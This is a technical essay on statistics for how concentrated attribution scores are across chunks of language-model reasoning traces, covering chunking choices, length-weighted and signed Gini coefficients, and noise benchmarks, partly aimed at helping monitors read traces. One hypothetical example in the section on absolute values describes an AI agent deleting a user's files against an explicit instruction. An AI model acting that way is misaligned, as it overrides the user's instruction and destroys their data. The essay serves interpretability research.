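According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of work that divides reasoning traces into steps starts a new step at every blank line, rather than at each sentence or after a fixed length. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives two reasons for this choice: models lay out their reasoning this way, and human annotations of an earlier set of solutions suggest that paragraph breaks often match changes of subgoal. It acknowledges that direct tests of cutting rules are scarce. *TRACES* (2026) finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is, and objects to treating each sentence as a step because one step in a complex mathematics problem often takes several sentences.

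Bogdan and colleagues see an advantage in sentences, which often coincide with the steps a language model picks out when asked to divide a trace. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) divided 100 traces first at blank lines and then into sentences, which raised the average from 111.7 pieces per trace to 182.3. The proportion of pieces containing only one kind of mental activity, such as deduction or organising information, rose from 73.2% to 89.0%. However, switching to sentences also lengthens a list of the top 5% from about six pieces to nine.

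Chang chose 16-token chunks so that differences in length wouldn't look like differences in influence, and to keep the computation manageable. Chang acknowledges that chunks of this size may miss the right level of detail, and suggests varying the size in future work.

The best unit can also depend on how the scores are computed. *Tokengeist* (2026) traced an AI agent's messages back to the earlier parts of a conversation they depended on, using both words and sentences as units. With averaged attention, sentences worked better in the versions that traced dependence back through several steps. Attention often spikes on punctuation and special tokens, and averaging over a sentence smooths out those spikes. With AttnTrace, another scoring method, words consistently worked better.

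Some researchers let a model decide where to cut. *Reasoning Jury* warns that a language model asked to mark the steps may put them in different places each time and may alter the text. *RREDCoT* (2026) instead uses the reasoning model's uncertainty. It splits the trace at simple markers such as line breaks, then repeatedly merges the neighbouring pieces with the lowest combined entropy until the desired number remains. Scoring these pieces takes less computation than scoring every token, which would require thousands of evaluations per trace.

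An adaptive rule that merges predictable text could make a trace's influence look much more even, because predictable text is probably also the text with the least influence. For example, if one of ten equal-length pieces holds all the influence, the Gini coefficient is 0.9. Merging the other nine into one piece lowers it to 0.5.

### Counting tokens instead of chunks

The repair is to count each chunk by its length. Let chunk $i$ contain a fraction $q_i$ of the trace's tokens and a share $p_i$ of its influence. Its influence density is $r_i = p_i/q_i$, where 1 is the average for the whole trace. Sort the chunks by density instead of by score, then draw the Lorenz curve with the cumulative fraction of tokens on the horizontal axis. Twice the area between this curve and the diagonal is the length-weighted Gini coefficient:

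$$G_{\text{len}} = \sum_{i<j} \left|\,p_i q_j - p_j q_i\,\right|.$$

The length-weighted coefficient equals the ordinary one when all chunks are equally long, but the two can differ greatly when lengths vary. For example, if each sentence's influence were proportional to its length, the ordinary coefficient would measure how unequal the sentence lengths are, while the length-weighted one would be zero. In the example with nine empty pieces, the length-weighted coefficient stays at 0.9 after the merger because the empty text still makes up 90% of the trace.

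Merging can never raise this coefficient as long as influence adds up. To prove it, merge chunks $a$ and $b$, and take any other chunk $j$. Before the merger, their two terms with $j$ are

$$\left|p_a q_j - p_j q_a\right| + \left|p_b q_j - p_j q_b\right|.$$

After $a$ and $b$ are merged, there is a single term, $\left|(p_a+p_b)q_j - p_j(q_a+q_b)\right|$. This is the absolute value of a sum whose parts appear separately in the earlier expression, so it can't be larger than that expression. The term comparing $a$ with $b$, which could not be negative, disappears. The coefficient therefore falls or stays the same, and it stays the same only if $a$ and $b$ had equal densities.

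The same argument works for other statistics, because the merged chunk has the density

$$r_{ab} = \frac{q_a r_a + q_b r_b}{q_a + q_b},$$

which is a weighted average of the two old ones. Merging has the same effect as taking influence from the tokens of the denser chunk and giving it to those of the other until all have an equal amount. By the transfer principle, concentration must fall. Erasing the boundary between two stretches of equal density then changes nothing, because on the Lorenz curve they are two parts of one straight line.

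The proof also covers splitting if it is read in reverse. Splitting a chunk leaves the curve unchanged if influence is spread evenly within the chunk, but otherwise raises concentration by revealing differences that the average had hidden.

All six chunks in Chang's example have the same nominal length. Merging chunks 2 and 3 lowers the length-weighted coefficient slightly, from 0.496 to 0.487, because both have little influence. Merging chunks 4 and 5 lowers it to 0.383, whereas the ordinary coefficient rises. The Herfindahl index rises in both cases because it measures how few pieces hold the influence, and a merger leaves fewer pieces.

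The result applies only when one set of chunks comes from merging another, as when an analyst joins pairs of 16-token chunks into 32-token ones. Sentences and 16-token chunks cross each other's boundaries, so either could give the higher value. The analyst also has to choose a measure of length. Tokens suit someone who pays for monitoring by the token, but models divide text into tokens differently, so words or characters may be better for comparing models.

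### Why information theorists already knew this

The length-weighted curve, which mathematicians call a relative Lorenz curve, compares how influence and text are distributed over the same chunks. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) proves that the curve for one distribution, $P_1$, lies on or above the curve for another, $P_2$, exactly when some rule for redistributing shares turns $P_2$ into $P_1$ and leaves the comparison distribution unchanged. For a trace, the comparison distribution is the text, and averaging the densities of two chunks is one such rule.

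An f-divergence measures how far two distributions differ. It has the form

$$D_f(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i q_i\, f\!\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(x) = x \ln x$ gives $\sum_i p_i \ln (p_i/q_i)$, the KL divergence of influence from text. With equal chunks this is the Theil index, so it is the natural length-weighted version. Choosing $f(x) = (x-1)^2$ gives the square of the length-weighted coefficient of variation. The Gini coefficient is not an f-divergence, but it responds to merging in the same way because it depends on the same curve.

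The data-processing inequality states that putting two distributions through the same process can't make them easier to tell apart, so no f-divergence between them can rise. Merging chunks is one such process, since it gives the same label to tokens that used to have different ones. *Entropy and relative entropy from information-theoretic principles* (2020) connects the inequality to Lorenz curves by ordering pairs of distributions according to which pair's curve lies lower. *On Data-Processing and Majorization Inequalities for f-Divergences with Applications* (2019) gives bounds on how much divergence a process can remove.

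The token-level Theil index equals the chunk-level index plus a weighted average of the inequality inside each chunk. Coarser cutting discards the second part, so the loss can be calculated exactly. In the example with 8% of tokens scattered at random, the token-level index is $\ln(1/0.08) = 2.53$ and the chunk-level index is 0.43, so about 83% of the measured concentration was inside the chunks. The effective number of tokens, as a fraction of the trace, rises from $e^{-2.53}$, or 8%, to $e^{-0.43}$, or 65%, so a monitor that could only read whole chunks would be able to skip little of the trace.

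The argument would still hold if influence were spread continuously over the text, with no smallest unit. Syrjänen (2025), in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, extends the Gini coefficient to continuous distributions by sorting the density from lowest to highest. A chunked trace would then be a stepwise approximation of the continuous influence curve, and larger chunks would flatten more of that curve.

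### When influence does not add up

The proof assumes that a merged chunk's influence equals the sum of its parts' influences. This is true by definition if an analyst adds the scores in a spreadsheet. It may not be true of the model, because hiding two chunks together can have a very different effect from the sum of hiding each separately. Even if the effects add up, influences with opposite signs can cancel when chunks are merged.

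Redundancy is one reason. Two passages that make the same point can each score close to zero, even though deleting both changes the answer. When each passage is indispensable, their scores add up to more than the effect of deleting both. If deleting either one lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.1, each scores 0.8, but deleting both can't lower the probability by 1.6.

*CUE-R* (2026) measured such effects with retrieved documents instead of reasoning steps. On 51 questions for which a model had at least two relevant passages, the study removed each passage alone and both together. In 19.6% of cases, removing both did more damage than either removal alone. In 13.7%, neither removal alone changed the answer, but removing both made it wrong. If the model can answer with either passage alone, the two are better described as substitutes, although the paper interprets this pattern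 as the passages being jointly necessary.

Reasoning traces seem to contain a lot of redundancy. Zhai and colleagues deleted steps one at a time from the traces of four models on MATH problems. At every difficulty level, more than 90% of these deletions did not change the answer that a judge model gave from the remaining steps. If a step's score records only whether its deletion changes the answer, the Gini coefficient must be above 0.9. But a block of ten steps that each score zero could still be essential.

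Nikankin and colleagues similarly found that, in the vast majority of cases, deleting a single step, replacing it with filler or paraphrasing it had no meaningful effect on whether the model could still reach the answer. They attribute this to redundancy and therefore test whole groups of steps in their main experiments. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) adds that early work, such as understanding the problem, tends to score too low because later text that builds on it remains in place.

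Attention can produce the same effect. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* shows that hiding a passage from an attention head rescales the head's weights on everything else so that they again add up to 1. Suppose two passages state the same fact and each receives 45% of a head's attention. Hiding one raises the other's weight to 82%, so the total on that fact falls only from 90% to 82%. Hiding both reduces it to zero. Chang's method blocks access to chunks in this way, so its scores for separate chunks can't be expected to add up to the score for those chunks combined.

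AttriCoT, the method in that paper, assumes that they do. It models the effect of deleting several units as the sum of their separate effects, which the paper lists as a limitation. A second version also deletes random pairs of units, which improved results on school word problems by less than 1%. This small gain is weak evidence that effects are additive, because the second version still fits an additive model and can't represent an interaction. The pairs also come from anywhere in the text, but the ones that matter for re-cutting are neighbours. With 100 units, only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs are neighbours.

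AttriCoT merges passages before scoring them, so the scores describe the merged units correctly. But it limits each trace to 100 passages, so longer traces get larger units, and their concentration values aren't comparable with those of short traces.

Anyone who re-cuts a trace therefore needs to score the new chunks by hiding or deleting them. The new scores can break the rule that merging never raises length-weighted concentration. For example, if four equally long chunks each score 1, the coefficient is zero. If the first two are merged and hiding them together has an effect of 4 instead of 2, the coefficient rises to 0.17. Such an increase means that the effects are not additive.

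The computation needed to repeat the measurement varies greatly by method. Chang's method took a median of 12 seconds per trace with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so trying 8-, 16- and 32-token chunks on the same traces would be practical. Bogdan and colleagues' method would require generating most of the continuations again for each new set of boundaries.

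## Scores with negative signs

Two of the six chunks in Chang's polynomial example have negative scores, and every calculation so far has used their absolute values. Whether that is reasonable depends on what a negative score means, which varies by method.

### What a minus sign can mean

In Chang's method, DRTC, a chunk has a positive score if it supports the path the reasoning took and a negative score if it opposes that path. The guide to Chang's case studies reverses the signs at one point, but the formula and the case studies match the definition given here.

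A chunk with a negative score can be correct. When Phi-4-Mini works on the polynomial problem, nine of its ten largest scores are negative, and the most negative chunk includes the true and useful observation that both sides of the equation are cubic polynomials. In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's attempt at the base-16 problem, a chunk where the model misreads the base as 6 scores −2.13, but a later chunk with the same misreading scores +1.23. Chang warns that the sign indicates direction relative to the path taken, not correctness.

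A negative score may also mean very little. LFM2.5-1.2B opens two of its traces with "Okay, let me try to tackle this problem", and the chunk with that phrase scores +2.22 in one trace and −1.99 in the other. Chang suggests that the negative score may reflect "weak, possibly noisy steering", although it is the second largest in magnitude in its trace. The scoring isn't random, so any such noise would have to come from the choice of settings. Rescaling could also make scores negative. If it subtracts the median effect at each pivot, about half the effects there become negative, whatever their original signs.

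In AttriCoT and in Bogdan and colleagues' sentence-to-sentence scores, a negative score means that one piece of text makes a later one less likely. With 100 reruns on each side, the standard error of Bogdan and colleagues' scores can reach 0.07, so a score of −0.05 could easily be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues remove the sign from the True Thinking Score by taking absolute values. Before that, the sign shows whether a step raises or lowers the probability of the model's own final answer. They call these steps helpful and harmful respectively, but the labels fit only if the answer is right, because a step that raises the probability of a wrong answer is harmful.

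### Why the usual formulas break down

Economists generally define inequality measures for amounts that can't be negative, as *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) does. Concentration describes how a total is divided, and without negative amounts, the most extreme division gives everything to one person. Negative amounts remove that limit. Two chunks whose scores add up to 1 could have scores of 0 and 1, −1 and 2, or −10 and 11, and the gap between them can grow without limit.

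Two totals are needed to describe signed scores. Net influence is the sum of the scores with their signs, and gross influence is the sum of their absolute values. With the signed scores sorted from lowest to highest, let

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (2i-N-1)\,s_{(i)}.$$

The ordinary Gini formula applied to signed scores is $D/(N \times \text{net})$. For the six scores, $D$ is 24.198 and net influence is 6.012, so the coefficient is 0.671, compared with 0.496 for the absolute values. The two negative chunks account for less than 7% of the gross influence, but restoring their signs raises the coefficient by about a third.

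The Lorenz curve also dips below zero at the start, with running totals of −6.8%, −7.5%, 0.5%, 12.9%, 49.8% and 100%. The top four chunks hold 107.5% of the net influence, which makes no sense as a share. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), which traces social trends back to individual users, has the same problem with two of its measures and notes that their "shares" are net shares that can fall outside 0 to 1.

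Other statistics fail too. Entropy requires the logarithm of each share, which is undefined for a negative share. The effective number based on squared shares can still be computed, but for two chunks with scores of 3 and −2 it is 0.08 of a chunk.

The signed Gini coefficient exceeds 1 when the area between the Lorenz curve and the horizontal axis is larger below the axis than above it. De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi (2019), in *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values*, found this in survey data on Italian households' financial capital gains, where the coefficient rose from 0.876 in 1987 to 3.380 in 2014. Over the same period, total losses rose from 7.9% to 58.5% of total gains, leaving a much smaller net total to divide by.

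The coefficient is meaningless when net influence is near zero, because a small change in one score can change the coefficient from a large positive number to a large negative one. If chunk 3 in the six-score example had a score of −6 instead of −0.41, net influence would fall to 0.42 and the coefficient would rise to 20.7. If the score were −6.5, net influence would be −0.08 and the coefficient would be −114.

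Switching to the coefficient of variation doesn't solve this, because it divides by the mean just as the Gini coefficient does, and both become unstable as positive and negative scores cancel. *Measuring inequality in society-oriented Lotka–Volterra-type kinetic equations* (2025) points out that the coefficient of variation does exist for any distribution with a nonzero mean, whereas the Gini coefficient needs positive values to stay between 0 and 1.

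### A trace with negative net influence

One of Chang's case studies shows that this can matter in practice. Ministral-3-3B must apply the function $(1+x)/(1-3x)$ nearly two thousand times, starting from 3. The results repeat in a cycle of three, so the efficient solution is to compute the first few and look for a pattern. Chang lists the ten chunks with the largest absolute scores.

| Chunk | Part of its text | Score |
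|---|---|---|
| 9 | "maybe x=3, but maybe it's better" | −3.5838 |
| 0 | "Okay, let's try to solve this problem" | −2.6963 |
| 10 | "to compute the general form" | −2.1506 |
| 2 | the value to find | −1.8071 |
| 37 | part of a fraction | −1.3859 |
| 6 | "compute the first few iterates to see if there's a" | +1.2177 |
| 7 | "pattern. Let's start with" | −1.0832 |
| 5 | "and so on. First" | +1.0313 |
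| 38 | part of a calculation | −1.0309 |
| 3 | "the nth iterate of the function" | −0.6867 |

The positive scores add up to 2.25 and the negative ones to −14.42, so net influence is −12.18 and gross influence is 16.67. The signed Gini coefficient is −0.651. Dividing by a negative total also reverses the sign of each share, so chunk 9, which has the strongest influence against the path taken, gets a share of +29%, while chunk 6, which has the strongest influence in favor of it, gets −10%.

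These are only ten of at least 39 chunks, and the others could make the total positive. Chang attributes the many negative scores to planning and hesitation before the model finds the right approach. But if the rescaling subtracts medians, the total may be negative only because effects below the median tend to be further from it than effects above it.

The amount of disagreement between the signs can be expressed as a cancellation ratio:

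$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{|\text{net}|}{\text{gross}}.$$

The ratio is 0 when all the scores have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely. It is 0.13 for the six scores and 0.27 for these ten. The ratio doesn't show which sign dominates, so it should be reported with the sign of the net total.

### Repairs to the Gini coefficient

The simplest fixes are to set negative values to zero, which the OECD suggests for incomes, or to drop them. De Battisti and colleagues recommend dropping them when they are less than 1% of the data and setting them to zero when they are between 1% and 5%. In Chang's two examples, 33% and 80% of the listed scores are negative. For the ten scores, setting negatives to zero gives a Gini coefficient of 0.808, and dropping them gives 0.041. Both methods discard 87% of the gross influence.

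Chen, Tsaur and Rhai proposed a correction in 1982, which Berrebi and Silber completed in 1985. It enlarges the denominator by using the area $A$ between the horizontal axis and the part of the Lorenz curve below it:

$$G_{\text{Chen}} = \frac{D}{N \times \text{net} \times (1+2A)}.$$

For the six scores, $A$ is 0.0235 and the coefficient falls from 0.671 to 0.641. The adjusted coefficient always lies between 0 and 1 when net influence is positive, and it satisfies the transfer principle. A transfer from a higher score to a lower one can only raise the Lorenz curve. This shrinks the area below the axis and enlarges the area under the rest of the curve, and both changes lower the coefficient.

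The correction is hard to interpret because its denominator depends on the particular pattern of negative scores. De Battisti and colleagues show that their version equals exactly 1 for both −10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 30 and −5, −3, −2, 1, 9, 20. They also calculated that if the households with the smallest gains in the Italian data for 2014 paid off everyone's losses, the signed Gini coefficient would fall from 3.380 to 0.989, but the corrected one only from 0.997 to 0.989.

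The correction could not be applied to the 2016 data because total losses exceeded total gains. Ho, Chow and Chau, in *Study Of The Wealth Inequality In The Minority Game*, avoid this problem by first dividing every amount by the net total. If that total is negative, the division reverses all the signs. The ten scores then have a coefficient of 0.598, but supporting chunks now count as debts and opposing chunks as wealth.

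Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi (2015), in *On the Gini coefficient normalization when attributes with negative values are considered*, proposed a different correction. With the totals of positive and negative scores fixed, $D$ is largest when one chunk has all the positive influence, another has all the negative influence and the rest have none. They divide by that maximum, which replaces the net total with the gross total:

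$$G_{\text{Raffinetti}} = \frac{D}{N \times \text{gross}}.$$

This gives 0.583 for the six scores and 0.475 for the ten. Their own formula uses $N-1$ instead of $N$, so it can reach 1 for a finite list but fails the cloning axiom, like the adjusted Gini coefficient.

*Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* (Inoua, 2021) suggests dividing by the mean absolute value instead of the mean. Since gross influence is $N$ times the mean absolute score, this is the same as the correction with $N$ above. It works whenever at least one score isn't zero, even if the positive and negative scores cancel.

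Another option is to draw separate Lorenz curves for the positive and negative scores. Ostasiewicz and Vernizzi make a similar split for income sources with mixed signs in *Decomposition of the Gini index*. If chunks with the opposite sign count as zeros, the six-score example has a Gini coefficient of 0.568 for positive influence and 0.800 for negative influence. The second coefficient is high, but it describes two chunks with very little influence, so each curve needs its total influence shown beside it.

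The two coefficients also explain what the Raffinetti correction measures. The gap between a score of 3 and a score of −2 is 5, which is the gap of 3 between their positive parts plus the gap of 2 between their negative parts. The same is true of every pair of chunks. It follows that

$$G_{\text{Raffinetti}} = \frac{P\,G_+ + M\,G_-}{P+M},$$

where $P$ and $M$ are the absolute totals of the positive and negative scores, and $G_+$ and $G_-$ are their separate Gini coefficients. Four chunks with scores of 1, −1, 1 and −1 therefore have a coefficient of 0.5 even though all are equally influential. On each of the two curves, half the chunks are zeros.

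Inoua also proposes an index that isn't a version of the Gini coefficient, the variance divided by the mean squared score. This index stays between 0 and 1 for signed scores, and for non-negative scores it equals Dniestrzański's angle measure. With signed scores,

$$1-I = \left(\frac{\text{net}}{\text{gross}}\right)^2 \times \frac{\text{gross}^2}{N\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

The first factor depends only on cancellation and the second only on the absolute scores. A trace can therefore have a high index because its influence is concentrated or because its scores have opposite signs. If net influence is zero, the index is 1 no matter how evenly influence is spread across the chunks.

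### Testing the repairs

All these statistics stay the same when every score doubles, and they all satisfy cloning if their formulas use $N$ rather than $N-1$. They respond differently to transfers. If three chunks have scores of −1, 1 and 3, transferring 1 from the middle score to the lowest changes the scores to 0, 0 and 3, and every statistic in the table becomes 0.667.

| Treatment of negative scores | Chang's six scores | Chang's ten scores | −1, 1, 3 |
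|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Gini | 0.671 | −0.651 | 0.889 |
| Chen correction | 0.641 | 0.598, signs reversed | 0.727 |
| Variance over mean square | 0.598 | 0.579 | 0.727 |
| Raffinetti correction | 0.583 | 0.475 | 0.533 |
| Gini, negatives set to zero | 0.568 | 0.808 | 0.500 |
| Gini of absolute values | 0.496 | 0.274 | 0.267 |
| Gini, negatives dropped | 0.352 | 0.041 | 0.250 |

The first three fall after the transfer, as the principle requires, and the other four rise. With separate curves for positive and negative scores, the positive coefficient rises from 0.500 to 0.667 and the negative one becomes undefined.

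Ostasiewicz and Vernizzi (2017), in *Decomposition and Normalization of Absolute Differences*, found a similar pattern when they used the smallest positive values to cancel all the negative ones. In one simulated data set of 10,000 values, a tenth of them negative, the signed Gini coefficient fell from 4.453 to 0.984, but the Raffinetti correction rose from 0.833 to 0.984. De Battisti and colleagues still recommend using the Raffinetti correction alongside the signed coefficient when more than 5% of values are negative. They add that in such cases the signed coefficient measures only variability relative to the mean, not concentration.

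When scores change from −1, 1 and 3 to 0, 0 and 3, concentration measured on absolute scores rises. This would be a fault if the scores were money, because someone has paid off a debt and inequality ought to fall. But the rise is correct if the question is how many chunks a monitor should read, because only one chunk now affects the reasoning, where all three did before. The transfer principle still applies to absolute scores, as long as the transfer moves influence from a stronger chunk to a weaker one and keeps the absolute total the same.

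The Gini coefficient of absolute values is therefore the best of these for measuring how few chunks have most of the influence, whether positive or negative. It also stays the same if a researcher swaps the definitions of positive and negative, which is useful because even a paper's own guide can mix them up. If negative scores are set to zero instead, reversing all the signs raises the coefficient for the six scores from 0.568 to 0.800.

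### When opposite signs share a chunk

Taking absolute values makes the result depend on where the trace is cut into chunks. In the polynomial example, neighbouring chunks 3 and 4 have scores of −0.4079 and +3.0206. If their effects add up, merging them reduces their gross influence from 3.43 to 2.61. Under the same assumption, merging chunks with scores of $a$ and $-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive, reduces gross influence by twice the smaller of $a$ and $b$.

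The loss can be much larger. In the table of ten scores, chunks 6 and 7 each contain part of the sentence in which the model decides to compute a few values and look for a pattern. Their scores are +1.22 and −1.08. A 32-token chunk containing both would score 0.13, so 94% of their gross influence would cancel out. Chang credits this idea with leading to the solution, yet the combined chunk would rank near the bottom of a list of the larger chunks.

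Even when effects add up perfectly, such cancellation also breaks the rule that merging chunks never raises length-weighted concentration. Four equally long chunks with scores of 1, −1, 1 and 1 have a length-weighted Gini coefficient of zero, computed from absolute scores. Merging the first two leaves half the text with no influence and raises the coefficient to 0.5. Merging never raises the cancellation ratio, because it leaves the net total unchanged and never increases the gross total. A trace treated as a single chunk has a cancellation ratio of zero, provided its net influence isn't zero. The ratio is therefore comparable only between traces divided into chunks in the same way.

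Some effects cancel before anyone takes absolute values, as when DRTC sums a chunk's effects over its pivots. Chang also groups chunks that bend the model's path in similar ways, and optionally labels each group with the sum of its signed scores. A group with one score of +3 and one of −3 would be labeled zero.

### What absolute values hide

Ranking chunks by absolute value can produce a misleading shortlist. The five largest scores in the table of ten are all negative, so someone who reads only the top five chunks would see only text that pushed against the path the model took. The two positive chunks, which Chang calls the main "supporting" influences, rank sixth and eighth. Ranking positive and negative scores separately would put them first and second on the positive list.

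The sign matters more when the reader has to explain a decision. For example, an AI agent might delete a user's files after recalling, in one chunk of its trace, the user's instruction to delete nothing (score −2) and arguing, in another, that deleting the files is quickest (score +2). A reader who saw only the absolute scores would rate the chunks as equally important and could conclude that the instruction shaped the decision. The signs show that the instruction weighed against deleting the files, which the agent did anyway.

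Gross and net totals each leave out information. Rychlicki, Kozaczewska and Jastrzębski, in *Dealing With Negative Observations While Calculating Inequalities*, question the usual practice of subtracting debts from wealth. They give the example of someone with a billion-dollar property and a billion-dollar mortgage, whose net wealth is zero but who doesn't live like someone who owns nothing. A trace with strong arguments on both sides can likewise have a net influence of zero. Its net total would suggest that nothing in the text mattered, while its gross total alone wouldn't show that the arguments conflicted.

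Dropping the signs does little harm when nearly all the scores have the same sign, because the absolute values then describe almost the same influence as the signed ones. It is also reasonable when the goal is to find text a reader can skip, although absolute values can make noise look like influence.

Zhao and colleagues have this second kind of purpose, since they want to measure a model's reliance on a step "regardless of direction". Their pruning experiment supports dropping the signs. On MATH problems, they could remove up to half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps, lowest-scoring first, and the model kept most of its accuracy. Removing the highest-scoring steps first quickly made the model worse. But a monitor can't tell from a high score whether a step led towards the model's answer or away from it, so someone investigating a wrong answer would have to recover the signs first.

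## Telling concentration apart from measurement noise

Measured scores contain errors, and taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. As a result, a trace in which no chunk matters can look concentrated. If every chunk had the same influence and it were measured without error, the Gini coefficient would be 0 and the top-5% share would be 5%. Real measurements never reach those values, so it is fairer to compare a trace's statistics with those the same measurement would give if all chunks had equal influence.

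### What pure noise looks like

Suppose that every chunk's true influence is zero and that its score is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $a$ and $b$ be two such scores, and let $m$ be the average absolute score. The larger of $|a|$ and $|b|$ equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|a+b| + |a-b|\bigr).$$

Both $a+b$ and $a-b$ are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so the larger absolute score averages $\sqrt{2}\,m$. The gap between the two is twice the larger minus their sum, which averages $2(\sqrt{2}-1)m$. The Gini coefficient is half the average gap divided by the average score:

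$$G = \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.414.$$

Scores more than $t$ standard deviations from zero account for a fraction $e^{-t^2/2}$ of the total. The top 5% lie beyond 1.96 standard deviations, so they account for 14.7%.

Errors often have heavier tails than this. If absolute scores follow an exponential distribution, the Gini coefficient is 0.5, and the top fraction $q$ of chunks holds $q(1-\ln q)$ of the total, or 20.0% for the top 5%. Squared Gaussian noise is more concentrated still, which matters because a KL divergence estimated from reruns behaves roughly like a squared error.

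| Statistic | Gaussian, absolute values | Exponential | Gaussian, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.414 | 0.500 | 0.637 |
| Top-5% share | 14.7% | 20.0% | 27.9% |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Theil index | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Normalised entropy, 168 chunks | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| $e^H$ as a fraction of all chunks | 75% | 66% | 48% |

These benchmarks apply to traces in which no chunk has any influence. If all chunks had the same influence $\mu$, well above the noise level $\sigma$, the Gini coefficient would be about $\sigma/(\mu\sqrt{\pi})$, or 0.19 when $\mu$ is three times $\sigma$. The right benchmark therefore depends on the ratio of influence to noise.

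### Chang's values against the benchmarks

In Chang's run of 500 MATH problems, the median Gini coefficient is 0.586 and the median top-5% share is 20.9%. The Gini coefficient is well above its Gaussian and exponential benchmarks, but the top-5% share is less than one percentage point above its exponential benchmark.

Chance alone would rarely lift exponential noise to 0.586 in a trace of the median length. The variance formula that de la Peña and colleagues derive gives a standard deviation of 0.022 for 168 exponential scores, so 0.586 is about four standard deviations too high. However, that calculation assumes that the noise is equally large for every chunk. If the standard deviations differ, the same argument as before gives

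$$G = \frac{\text{average of } \sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}{\text{average of } \sigma_i} - 1,$$

where the upper average covers all pairs of chunks.

Noise could be larger in some chunks just because of their position. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Chang finds that chunks next to a pivot have 3.15 times the average absolute score of distant ones. With eight pivots, at most 24 chunks contain a pivot or lie next to one, about a seventh of a 168-chunk trace. If Gaussian noise were 3.15 times as large in that seventh, the Gini coefficient would be 0.48 and the top-5% share 22.3%. This share is higher than the one Chang reports, even though no chunk in the calculation has any influence.

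Zero scores could account for the rest of the gap. Chunks after the last pivot cannot influence any pivot, so they score zero if the calculation includes them. If 29% of a trace's chunks score zero and the other scores are only Gaussian noise, the Gini coefficient is 0.584, very close to Chang's median, and the top-5% share is 19.5%.

Chang's two values don't establish whether the scores are noise. DRTC gives identical scores when repeated, so its equivalent of random error is the variation in scores caused by arbitrary settings, such as the number of pivots. Clipping may hide chunks whose influence was truly exceptional, and subtracting a median can raise the Gini coefficient. The best benchmark would be simulated noise that is scaled, clipped and weighted in the same way as the real effects.

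The median top-1 share over the 500 problems, however, is 8.9%, whereas the largest of 168 exponential scores holds only 3.4% of the total on average. If Chang scored all 168 chunks, the top chunk stands out far more than noise would explain. The other eight chunks in the top 5% would then share about 12% of the influence, or 1.5% each, compared with 2.2% each under exponential noise. This looks more like one prominent chunk than a shortlist of nine. The inference is rough because the medians may come from different traces. It also depends on the number of scores, since exponential noise would produce a top-1 share of 7.8% with only 60 chunks.

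### One Gini coefficient, very different tails

The Gini coefficient could not have revealed that prominent chunk, because it responds weakly to extreme values. Inoua shows that an exponential distribution and a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5 both have a Gini coefficient of 0.5, even though the Pareto distribution has infinite variance. The top 5% hold 20% of the total in the exponential distribution and 37% in the Pareto distribution, while the top 1% hold 5.6% in the exponential and 21.5% in the Pareto.

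Inoua traces this to the numerator of the coefficient. With scores sorted from weakest to strongest, raising the $k$-th score by a small amount changes half the average gap at the rate

$$\frac{2}{N^2}\left(k - \frac{N+1}{2}\right),$$

which depends on the chunk's rank but not on the size of its score. The variance, by contrast, responds more strongly the further a score is from the mean.

A weak response to extremes helps when the extremes are errors. A statistic based on squares would depend mostly on the enormous scores that rare answers can produce in Bogdan and colleagues' method. Inoua accepts this argument for contaminated data but rejects it for distributions whose extremes are genuine. An analyst who doesn't know which case applies can compare the Gini coefficient with a top share. A Pareto distribution with Chang's Gini coefficient of 0.586 would have a top-5% share of 46%. The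 reported share is 20.9%, which rules out a tail of that kind in the clipped scores.

### Has anyone measured the concentration of a null?

A null is a version of the measurement designed to exclude the effect of interest. Chang uses one, but to compare the size of effects. This null keeps the pivots and the length of the hidden text the same, but moves the hidden text to a random place. In the 500-problem run, text chosen by the method had a larger average effect than random text in 355 traces. On the smaller set of 24 problems, the median was also larger for all four models, although the confidence intervals for Ministral-3-3B overlap almost completely.

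Larger effects are not necessarily more concentrated, and Chang does not report a Gini coefficient or top-5% share for the random text. No research on reasoning traces seems to report such a figure.

A null for concentration has to remove the effect before the scores are computed. Shuffling the finished scores among the chunks would not work, because concentration statistics ignore order and every shuffle would give exactly the original value. Chang does use a shuffle, but to test whether two kinds of score are correlated.

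*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) corrects for chance when measuring how unevenly each user of Reddit or Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, spreads comments over communities. To estimate the Gini coefficient expected by chance, it keeps the user's number of comments, assigns each comment at random to one of a limited set of communities, and recomputes the coefficient, ten times per user. The correction can be large. If ten comments fall at random into ten communities, the coefficient over those communities averages 0.48, even though the user has no preference.

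Reruns of a reasoning trace allow a similar test. For each sentence, an analyst can pool the answers from the runs with and without it, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recompute the score. Any difference between the groups is then due to chance. After repeating this for every sentence, the analyst can compute the Gini coefficient and top-5% share of the resulting null scores.

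### Why estimated divergences are too high

Noise can also make influence look more even than it is. For a sentence with no effect, the errors in a KL divergence don't average out, because it can't be negative. If there are $k$ reasonably common answers, $m$ runs in one set and $n$ in the other, the estimate averages roughly

$$\frac{k-1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

when the true value is zero. After filtering, Bogdan and colleagues have on average about 50 runs without a sentence ($m$) and 100 with it ($n$). With five possible answers, a sentence with no effect would then score about 0.06 on average. With only ten runs left after filtering, it would score 0.22.

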